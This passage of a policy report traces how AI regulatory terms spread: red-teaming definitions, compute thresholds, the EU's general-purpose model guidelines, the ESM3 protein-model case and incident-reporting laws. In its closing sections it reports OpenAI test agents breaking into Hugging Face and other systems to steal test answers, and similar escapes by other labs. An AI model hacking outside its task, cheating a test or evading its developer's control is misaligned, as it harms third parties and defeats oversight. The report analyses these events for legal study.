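A better candidate is *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, July 2025). Its working definition is "structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems", typically in controlled environments and with the developers' collaboration. This matches the order's first sentence almost phrase for phrase, but the paper does not mention the order or give any other source for the definition. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta may well have taken it from the two papers just described, since they cite both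 and each quotes the order at length.

When researchers repeat legal wording without thinking of the law, that would normally be strong evidence of spillover, but the evidence is weaker here because Majumdar and colleagues repeat the order's definition of red-teaming and then argue for something else. They think red-teaming should start before anyone builds a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and continue until the system is retired. They also object to treating it as strictly adversarial. The order's definition was loose enough to introduce their view, but they would have held that view without it.

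Other researchers found the term no clearer after the order was revoked. In a revised version of *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) say that what counts as AI red-teaming "remains fuzzy". They note the revocation and predict that red-teaming will appear in later regulation anyway. In January 2026, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues complained in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term had acquired an "overly broad sense", which made their own argument harder to frame, so they confined their detailed discussion to jailbreaking. As evidence of the confusion, they quoted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the "lack of clarity" over the definition. That remark dates from October 2023, the month of Biden's order, and Feffer and his co-authors had also quoted it.

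### What happened to "dual-use foundation model"

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* in June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register, introduces the term "covered frontier model" and uses neither of the two terms from 2023.

| | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Covered frontier model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that matter | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control and other serious risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
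| Who sets the threshold | The Commerce Department, with 10^26 and 10^23 operations in the meantime | The director of the National Security Agency, using classified tests |
| What developers do | Report to the government | Give the government up to 30 days' early access, if they wish |

The new term covers a different set of models from the old one. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would have been a dual-use foundation model, but would not be a covered frontier model. Researchers would struggle to adopt the new term because the tests that define it are secret. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but an outsider who wrote that a model was "covered" would usually be guessing.

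The older phrase "dual-use foundation models" survives in some official documents. Biden's order required NIST to write guidance on secure software development for these models, and NIST published it in July 2024 with the phrase in the title. The title shows only that officials once used the phrase. The three research papers on red-teaming from after the revocation use "generative AI" instead, but this is weak evidence, because none of them needed a term for only the dangerous models.

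"Red-teaming", by contrast, is still a common term in official writing. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its report on the 2026 order, that developers who take part may face more probing questions about their "red-teaming results". The order never mentions red-teaming.

### How 10^26 reached the states

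State legislatures have used the order's computing threshold, 10^26 operations, more than either term. In August 2024, while Biden's order was in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill for models that had cost more than $100 million and taken more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train, but the governor vetoed it. The state's 2025 law on frontier models, passed after the revocation, also sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and New York's RAISE Act uses 10^26 too.

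California's drafters left out the label "dual-use foundation model" and the lower threshold for biological models. They made the 10^26 threshold part of the definition of a "frontier model", whereas Biden's order had used it as a stopgap to decide which models companies had to report until officials found something better. The four-fifths rule had likewise changed from a guide into a definition.

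The EU's negotiators probably copied the AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation from the order. The wording is identical, including the phrase "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent", and the negotiators settled their text after Biden had signed the order. The EU's threshold counts only floating-point operations, whereas the order's threshold also counted integer operations, so a developer could not avoid the order's threshold by training with whole numbers.

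### Why some of it lasted

The order's authority is one possible explanation. The order never bound researchers, but it contained an official sentence they could quote, which probably explains the wording in Majumdar and colleagues' paper. It does not explain their use of the word "red-teaming", which is much older. In a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and from the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams test the security of classified systems. AI companies were red-teaming language models before Biden's order and would almost certainly have continued without it.

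The older practice of security red-teaming does not give the term a clear meaning in AI either. A security red team imitates an attacker and may trick employees into giving up passwords or try to enter a building. AI red-teamers often try to make a chatbot say something bigoted. Gillespie and colleagues point out that an ordinary user might cause this by accident. AI developers took the name and the idea of playing the adversary from security practice, but they disagree about the rest of the term's meaning.

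Convenience is the most plausible explanation for California's use of 10^26. Legislators who need a compute threshold can avoid a long argument by taking one that already exists. If California's drafters had been deferring to the order's authority, they would have had as much reason to take its biological threshold. Authority may still have played a part in SB 1047, since matching the federal rule at the time would have spared companies a second calculation. By 2025 there was no federal rule to match, but the drafters could copy the number from their own vetoed bill.

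These explanations fit the facts, but one revocation is too little evidence to confirm them. "Red-teaming" may have lasted because it was older than "dual-use foundation model", because it was shorter, or because several companies already used it. The order was also in force so briefly that even an excellent definition might not have caught on. Separating these causes would require comparing many repealed definitions, including some that people had used for years and some that no other legislature had copied. The 10^26 threshold can no longer help with this comparison, because developers who use it today may simply be following California law.

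## July 2025 to 2026: applying the EU definition to actual models

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. A company could read the Act's definition of such a model and still not know whether its own product had "significant generality". On 18 July, the European Commission tried to settle this by adding a compute threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold was new, whereas California's legislators were copying theirs that year from a revoked executive order.

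The European Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it also says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Generality as a number

The Commission thought it impossible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do, because such models differ so much. It also wanted a condition that small companies could check easily. It therefore adopted an "indicative criterion", under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text, including computer code, or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission favours language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which makes a wider range of tasks possible than any other kind of output.

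The compute figure is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk. It comes from a recital suggesting that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models of very roughly that size at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set a lower threshold, based on a list that included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later dropped these models, reasoning that academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research and so they did not represent what the Act should cover. It does not claim that they were less general than commercial models of the same size. The change may spare universities some paperwork, but it also means the threshold partly reflects a decision about whom to regulate.

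A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can only do a narrow set of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it is general-purpose if it can do a wide range. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. It generates text and has ten times the necessary compute, but it isn't general-purpose because transcribing is all it does well. This exception excludes the speech-recognition tool that the Council's 2022 draft would have covered.

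The Commission gives nine examples of models outside the definition. It says six of them meet the criterion and are excluded only because they are narrow. Two of those six sharpen or repair images and should not have met the criterion, since they do not turn text into images. The criterion works well for ordinary cases. Companies can tell without legal advice that a big chatbot is covered and a chess program is not. In unusual cases the answer again depends on how many tasks make a "wide range", and the guidelines are as vague about that as the Act.

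### Counting the operations

A provider has to estimate its training compute to use either threshold. For the usual kind of large language model, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6PD

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words the company trains the model on. For each token, the computer first runs the model to get a prediction. This "forward pass" takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

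These are three invented models and their position relative to the 10^25 threshold:

| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, plus 27 trillion tokens of private synthetic text | 6.3 × 10^24 + 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) | 1.008 × 10^25 | Yes, just |

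In the last row, the company has an earlier version of the smaller model write 27 trillion tokens of text. It discards most of this text and includes the best in the 15 trillion tokens of training data. The Commission counts the forward passes for all 27 trillion tokens, because the company needed the discarded text to select the rest. These passes add about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the model over the threshold.

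The company could bring the total back to 6.3 × 10^24 by making the synthetic text publicly accessible, since the Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to generate public data. Providers may also leave out failed text-generation experiments whose results they discarded. The compute spent on rejected text therefore counts only if some of the batch was good enough to use. Compute for red-teaming and other testing doesn't count, because testing doesn't make a model more capable.

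Providers may use an estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, so a company that honestly estimates 7.7 × 10^24 might really have used 10^25. The Commission wants notifications to give the figure to two significant digits. The company in the last row would therefore report 1.0 × 10^25, the same figure as the threshold, although the presumption applies only above it.

The choice of method can matter more than the margin. A provider may multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved, instead of using the formula. The Commission did this for two of its eight unnamed models. For one of them, a language model with a billion parameters, it assumed that the chips ran at half their peak speed and got 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the formula, that would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as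 many as any other language model on the list for which the Commission gives a token count. The chips probably ran well below half their peak speed or also did other work.

The 10^23 threshold is also high for a model with only a billion parameters, which by the formula would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach it. A model of that size trained on 3 trillion tokens would use 1.8 × 10^22, although it might well count as general under the recital. One model on the Commission's list also falls short, at 7.5 × 10^22. It has 3.8 billion parameters, the same number as Phi-3, a capable Microsoft model.

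The most generous rule concerns distillation, in which a company trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent". A provider doesn't have to count the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model in the table generates 2 trillion tokens of private text, and the company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on this text and 13 trillion other tokens. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the parent's text takes another 1.6 × 10^24, for a total of about 2.3 × 10^24. If the parent's training counted too, the total would be 3.8 × 10^25. A distilled model could therefore have much of the capability that makes its parent one of the most advanced models and still escape the presumption. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only if it knew about it.

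### When another company changes the model

Companies often train someone else's model further. The Act does not specify when this makes them providers themselves. According to the Commission, it does so only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

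If the number of parameters stays the same, a third of the compute means about a third of the training tokens. A company would therefore have to train the 400-billion-parameter model on more than 5 trillion tokens to become the provider of the modified version. If the company does not know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For the same model, this lowers the limit to about 1.4 trillion tokens.

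A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company, as its new provider, takes on all the duties that apply to such models.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the indicative one-third threshold, and says that the rule is mainly meant for a time when companies use more compute on them. The rule is poorly suited to changes in safety training. Someone who wanted a model to stop refusing dangerous requests might need to train it on only 100 million tokens, a 150,000th of the original 15 trillion. That would fall far below the threshold but could greatly change the risk, which is supposed to be part of the underlying test. Even a small adapter changes the model under the definitions that Sun and colleagues proposed.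 The guidelines also treat it as a change, but usually not one that makes anyone new responsible for the model.

One alternative is to judge a modified model by its behaviour. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing the abilities of the two versions, or their answers to individual questions. They also consider indirect measures, such as the compute or data used for the change. They concede that it is hard to say how much a model's behaviour must change before it becomes a new model, and they call for experiments on how well the indirect measures predict changes in behaviour. The Commission's threshold of a third of the compute is easy to check, but the Commission offers little evidence that behaviour changes significantly there rather than at a tenth or a thousandth.

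### What "model", "most advanced" and "systemic risk" now mean

The Commission applies a different rule when a company changes its own model. In its view, a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and everything the same provider later does to it, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission would count a raw model, the chatbot that the company makes from it and an update six months later as one model, whereas AI researchers would normally call them three models and report separate results for each.

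This sense of "model" is meant to extend a provider's duty to assess risks beyond the day of release, without making the provider start again with every update. It also means that providers must keep counting compute, because any used after release adds to the model's total. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would cross the upper threshold if its provider used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it after release.

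The same rule can also delay a provider's duties. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this grace period to their whole life cycle. On a literal reading, a much-improved version released in late 2026 would not have to comply until August 2027 if it descended from the training run of a model on the market in July 2025. A competing model with the same abilities but a new training run would have to comply from its release.

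The Commission also expects the standard for the upper tier, the capabilities of "the most advanced" models, to keep changing. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities more often want a fixed standard, such as whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. A model that meets such a standard remains dangerous after someone releases a better one.

The compute threshold does not move automatically, so as training budgets grow, more models will exceed 10^25 FLOP without being anywhere near the best, and their providers should find it easier to rebut the presumption. The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, along with benchmark results, which the provider may forecast if training is not complete. A provider's duties continue while it waits for a decision. The guidelines describe a later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated,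 so it is unclear how an ageing model that rightly entered the tier through its compute would leave it. (The Commission's research centre has published a separate study of how to recognise such models, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*.)

If a provider concedes that its model is among the most advanced but argues that its safeguards make it safe, the Commission will not remove the label. On the Commission's reading, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep reducing. "Systemic risk" in this sense is close to what risk managers call inherent risk, the danger before any safeguards are applied. Many safety researchers are more interested in the danger that remains afterwards. A model could be "safe" in NIST's sense, because it does not endanger anyone under defined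 conditions, and still be a model "with systemic risk" under the EU definition.

The Commission has good reason to ignore safeguards here. If safeguards removed a model from the upper tier, its provider would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them. Biden's order likewise counted dangerous models as dual-use even if their developers had added protections. But this leaves the provider of one of the most advanced models with very few arguments against the classification. In practice, contesting "systemic risk" means contesting how capable a model is, so the definition of the risk itself again has little effect on which models are classified this way.

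### The protein model ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, should carry the duties of the upper tier, but that the Commission's reading in its guidelines leaves it out. A user supplies partial information about a protein, such as some of its amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its biological function, and the model fills in the rest.

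Their case for calling ESM3 general-purpose is better than one might expect. The model can generate new proteins, predict their structure, annotate their functions and refine a design over several rounds, with little retraining for each task. The recital about models with a billion parameters does not mention language, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The legislators also gave biological sequences as an example of an input or output type in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models, and mentioned biological weapons among the risks in Recital 110. It would be odd if they then excluded every model that works only with biology.

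The Act also contains evidence against them. Another recital lists text, audio, images and video as typical outputs of a general-purpose model, so the reference to biological sequences might be to a chatbot that can also read DNA. ESM3's tasks also may not be "distinct". A biologist might count five tasks, while a lawyer might see five stages of one task, protein design. Uuk and colleagues had found the same difficulty in the lists of tasks they examined. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how finely to divide work into tasks.

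The Commission's criterion seems to exclude ESM3 because the model does not generate human language. ESM3 also looks similar to one of the Commission's examples of an excluded model, which simulates weather or "physical systems". Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines offer no clear route by which a model like ESM3 could count. This is too strong, because the guidelines also allow exceptions for models that miss the criterion but are general enough. To include ESM3 this way, the Commission would have to accept that a model can be general within a single field, and the guidelines don't indicate whether it would.

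The compute figures are also doubtful. Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest ESM3 model took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's threshold, to train on 771 billion tokens. But the 6PD formula (six times parameters times training tokens) gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for that model, less than a tenth of the threshold. The larger figure probably belongs to the biggest version, which has 98 billion parameters and would reach that figure after a little more than two passes through the data.

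Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the smallest version, which anyone can download and run. The biggest version is available only through its developer's online service, which filters requests for safety. If the arithmetic is right, only the biggest version passes the compute part of the criterion, and the smallest fails both parts even though it is the easiest to misuse.

Sceptics also doubt that protein models add much to the danger. Peppin and others, in a 2025 paper that Qureshi and colleagues cite, think that current biological tools are unlikely to make real attacks easier and that few robust models of the risk exist. Qureshi and colleagues reply by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could plausibly help with four. They argue that making several steps easier can raise the chance of completing an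 attack, even if the tool alone can't get an attacker through every step.

The reply is valid but limited. If each of seven independent steps had a 50% chance of success, an attacker would have less than a 1% chance of completing them all, and raising four of the chances to 75% would bring that to about 4%. But if one of the other steps is nearly impossible for most people, the overall chance stays close to zero for them however much the four chances rise. Qureshi and colleagues admit that their ratings are subjective, that they measured nothing, and that their chain combines obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access into a single step.

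Under the Act, a model must be general to count as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, however much harm it could do. Proof that ESM3 is dangerous would therefore not be enough to put it in that category. Biden's order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for reporting biological models, which did not require them to be general.

Qureshi and colleagues would like the Commission to designate ESM3 now, on a broader reading of "generality", and then revise the guidelines. Neither step requires new legislation. They also consider asking legislators to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general. An amendment would take longer, but it fits their argument best, since most of their evidence concerns danger. EU controls on exporting goods with military uses might also help, although they would do less about misuse inside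 the Union.

ESM3 also shows how the Commission's use of "open-source" differs from a common one. Qureshi and colleagues call the smallest version open-source because people can download it freely. Its developer offers it free for academic and research purposes. The Commission does not count a licence limited to research or non-commercial use as open-source, so a model with that restriction would not qualify for the Act's exemptions for open models.

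### Testing abilities directly

The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and says that it may use benchmarks in future. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, had assembled a group of outside experts whose work informed the guidelines. Four of them designed a test that does not rely on compute at all. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from psychologists' theories of intelligence and a list of 14 mental abilities. They choose four as the most relevant:

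- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

A model can fail a logic question because it misunderstands the wording, so an ordinary benchmark score doesn't reliably show which ability the model lacks. Burden and colleagues therefore use more than 16,000 questions, each rated for how much of each ability it demands. To measure a model's reasoning at a given level, an evaluator keeps only questions that demand that level of reasoning and no higher level of any other ability. The model's reasoning ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

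To make the levels meaningful, Burden and colleagues suggest comparing them with human performance. For instance, about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. This becomes impractical at the top of the scale, because at level 5 a researcher would need to test roughly 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer.

Someone must then combine the four results into a yes or no. Burden and colleagues compare several ways of doing so, which can give different answers for the same model. For example, a model that reaches level 4 in three abilities and level 1 in the fourth has an ordinary average of 3.25, but its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, is about 2.3. With a pass mark of 3, the model would be general-purpose by the first method but not by the second. Burden and colleagues recommend neither a method nor a pass mark, and say that regulators would have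 to keep both under review.

Burden and colleagues' approach measures what the Act's definition describes, and it could help with disputed cases. It could not replace the compute threshold as a first check, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The result also depends on which tools the model can use during the test, such as web search or a calculator, and the researchers leave that choice to policymakers.

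ESM3 would probably not qualify under this test either. Burden and colleagues want evaluators to adapt the questions to the kinds of input and output each model handles, but it is hard to see how to ask a model that produces only proteins about counterfactuals or everyday reasoning. Qureshi's group and the Commission disagree about whether a model that can do many things in one science has "significant generality". Better measurement will not resolve that disagreement, because measuring generality by these four abilities already assumes one answer.

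### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left both tiers of general-purpose models in place. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists the main changes, which include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. It also dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, almost certainly a mistake for 2025.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider that misjudges which tier its model belongs to now risks a fine or restricted market access.

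The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, began by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

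Sources differ on how many companies received requests. Mondaq reports that the requests about training data alone went to more than 30 companies. In the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most developed models had received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright and data. Her figures are more plausible because they roughly add up to the total of more than 30 reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

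Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, had seen the office take a cooperative approach until August. He infers from the requests that officials now expect companies to have checked for themselves whether their models are general-purpose and whether they have systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the duties that apply only to them. The label therefore determines what a company must explain before any court considers whether the label is right.

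On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems during tests, a spokesman for the Commission said that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out that a request for information does not prove that a company has broken the law.

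## 2025 and 2026: legal definitions of catastrophe and incident, and how developers use them

The AI Office can question a company only if it knows roughly what to ask. The EU and three American states therefore also require developers to report serious incidents caused by their most powerful models without being asked, which means the rules must define how serious an incident has to be. A real case soon tested these definitions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a Californian official said afterwards that OpenAI had no duty to report it to the state.

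### One definition of catastrophe in three states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), generally known as SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage "catastrophic risks". All developers of frontier models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

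New York's legislators had passed the RAISE Act with a different central term, "critical harm", which meant 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A deal with the governor then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* dates the signature on the amendment to 27 March 2026.

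The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses this definition, apart from trivial differences. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

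The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of this term. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, summarises the Code's reporting deadlines, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that signatories must always assess.

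| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Covered model | "Frontier model": a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk: presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission |
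| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Every provider of such a model |
| Severe harm | "Catastrophic risk": one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or damage property by over $1 billion | Same | Same | "Systemic risk": no figures. The Code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
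| Reportable incident | "Critical safety incident": four kinds, three of which require actual harm | Same | Same | "Serious incident": a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

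The three states' agreement on 50 is convenient for companies, but they did not reach that number independently. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an early draft of SB 53 as covering risks of more than 100 deaths, and a later committee analysis gave the figure as 50. The state's vetoed 2024 bill had used "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage. The current statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify, although summaries often give the test as 50 deaths.

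The numbers are only half of the definition. The harm must also come from one incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

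A model that miscalculated drug doses and killed 60 patients in one hospital would therefore not pose a "catastrophic risk" under California's definition, because a careless mistake is not one of the kinds of conduct the law lists. The definition would also exclude a chatbot that led 60 users to suicide in separate incidents, because it requires a single incident. In the EU, a single death can be a serious incident. The states also exclude readily available information, lawful federal activity, and any fall in the value of a company's shares.

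California's drafters based their definition of the covered model on earlier definitions. Their "foundation model" is trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "distinctive tasks", which is nearly the wording that the European Parliament proposed in 2023 and the EU's negotiators dropped. A foundation model must also be an "artificial intelligence model", which the statute defines as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The OECD and NIST use that wording to define an AI *system*. Sun and colleagues would object that this erases the boundary between models and systems that they want legislators to draw, though it may do little harm here, because it is mainly the compute threshold that determines which models are covered.

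### Four named risks in Europe

The Act's definition of systemic risk leaves room to argue about whether a particular risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The Code removes much of that room for its signatories. They have some discretion in the process they must follow to identify systemic risks, but they must treat the four named risks as systemic risks of their model whatever the result.

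The Code describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The American statutes have no counterpart to harmful manipulation. A model that swung an election without causing physical harm or damage would be a central case under the Code, but it would not pose a catastrophic risk under California law, however large its influence.

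Officials defined systemic risk, but signatories still decide for themselves how much of it is too much. According to the European Commission, each signatory sets "systemic risk tiers" and explains why a given tier is acceptable. SB 53 likewise defines catastrophic risk but lets developers set the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. Their frameworks must describe those thresholds.

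### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. They ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, whose hacking abilities OpenAI had been testing internally with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents also had other victims, including a customer of the company Modal Labs, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database.

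Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the three state laws would require a report of these events. The definition of a critical safety incident has four branches:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
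- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, which rules out everything except deception. Most English speakers would say that OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the statute requires a report of lost control only if somebody dies or is injured. Unlike the definition in the bumble bee case, which was broader than ordinary usage, this one is much narrower. A court could hardly apply the ordinary meaning instead, because the statute explicitly requires death or injury.

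Arnold and Llerena think each element of the deception branch is open to dispute:

1. *Deception.* The agents got round restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means they had, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody had reported whether they tried to hide it.
2. *Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.* The agents were in a test, but as far as Arnold and Llerena know it was a test of hacking in a closed environment, and OpenAI did not design it to provoke an attack on another company. This element is arguably met.
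3. *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited losses is a long way from 50 casualties or a billion dollars.

They probably underrate the last element. The definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of conduct, including unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control. If a developer learns that its agents will do both without being asked, that is fairly direct evidence about the risk, even if this victim suffered little harm. The statute does not specify whether the risk must have increased since last month, since the previous model, or compared with what the developer believed the day before.

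California's officials took the narrower view. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, and that none triggered the law either. An official's opinion does not bind a court, but a developer is unlikely to be penalised for agreeing with the office that receives the reports.

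Snow's remark strongly suggests that OpenAI filed no mandatory report. If the 15 days had started with OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, they would have ended on 5 August, before the hearing. The remark does not rule out an informal notice, and outsiders could not check because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state will publish its first anonymised summary of reviewed incidents in 2027, which may well omit the best-known incident of 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and they would have left the same doubt because they contain the same four branches.

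SB 53 gives officials another way to learn of such events. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so the risk can exist even if no harm has occurred. A large developer's framework must cover the danger that a model circumvents oversight. By default, the developer must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It can submit the summary through the confidential channel on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A careful account of what happened in July 2026 would belong in that summary. But the duty covers "any assessment", so it depends on the developer having made one. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty gives a company a reason to skip an assessment, or do it less rigorously, if the law sets no minimum standard for it.

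The European definition comes closer to covering this case, though nobody died and there was no sign of lasting damage to critical infrastructure. The agents may have infringed fundamental rights if they took personal data, but according to KQED, it was still unclear in late July whether they had taken any customer or partner data. Damage to property would have to be "serious", and DLA Piper complains that many words in this definition are vague or undefined. The Code is clearer. Its schedule gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it expressly includes cyberattacks.

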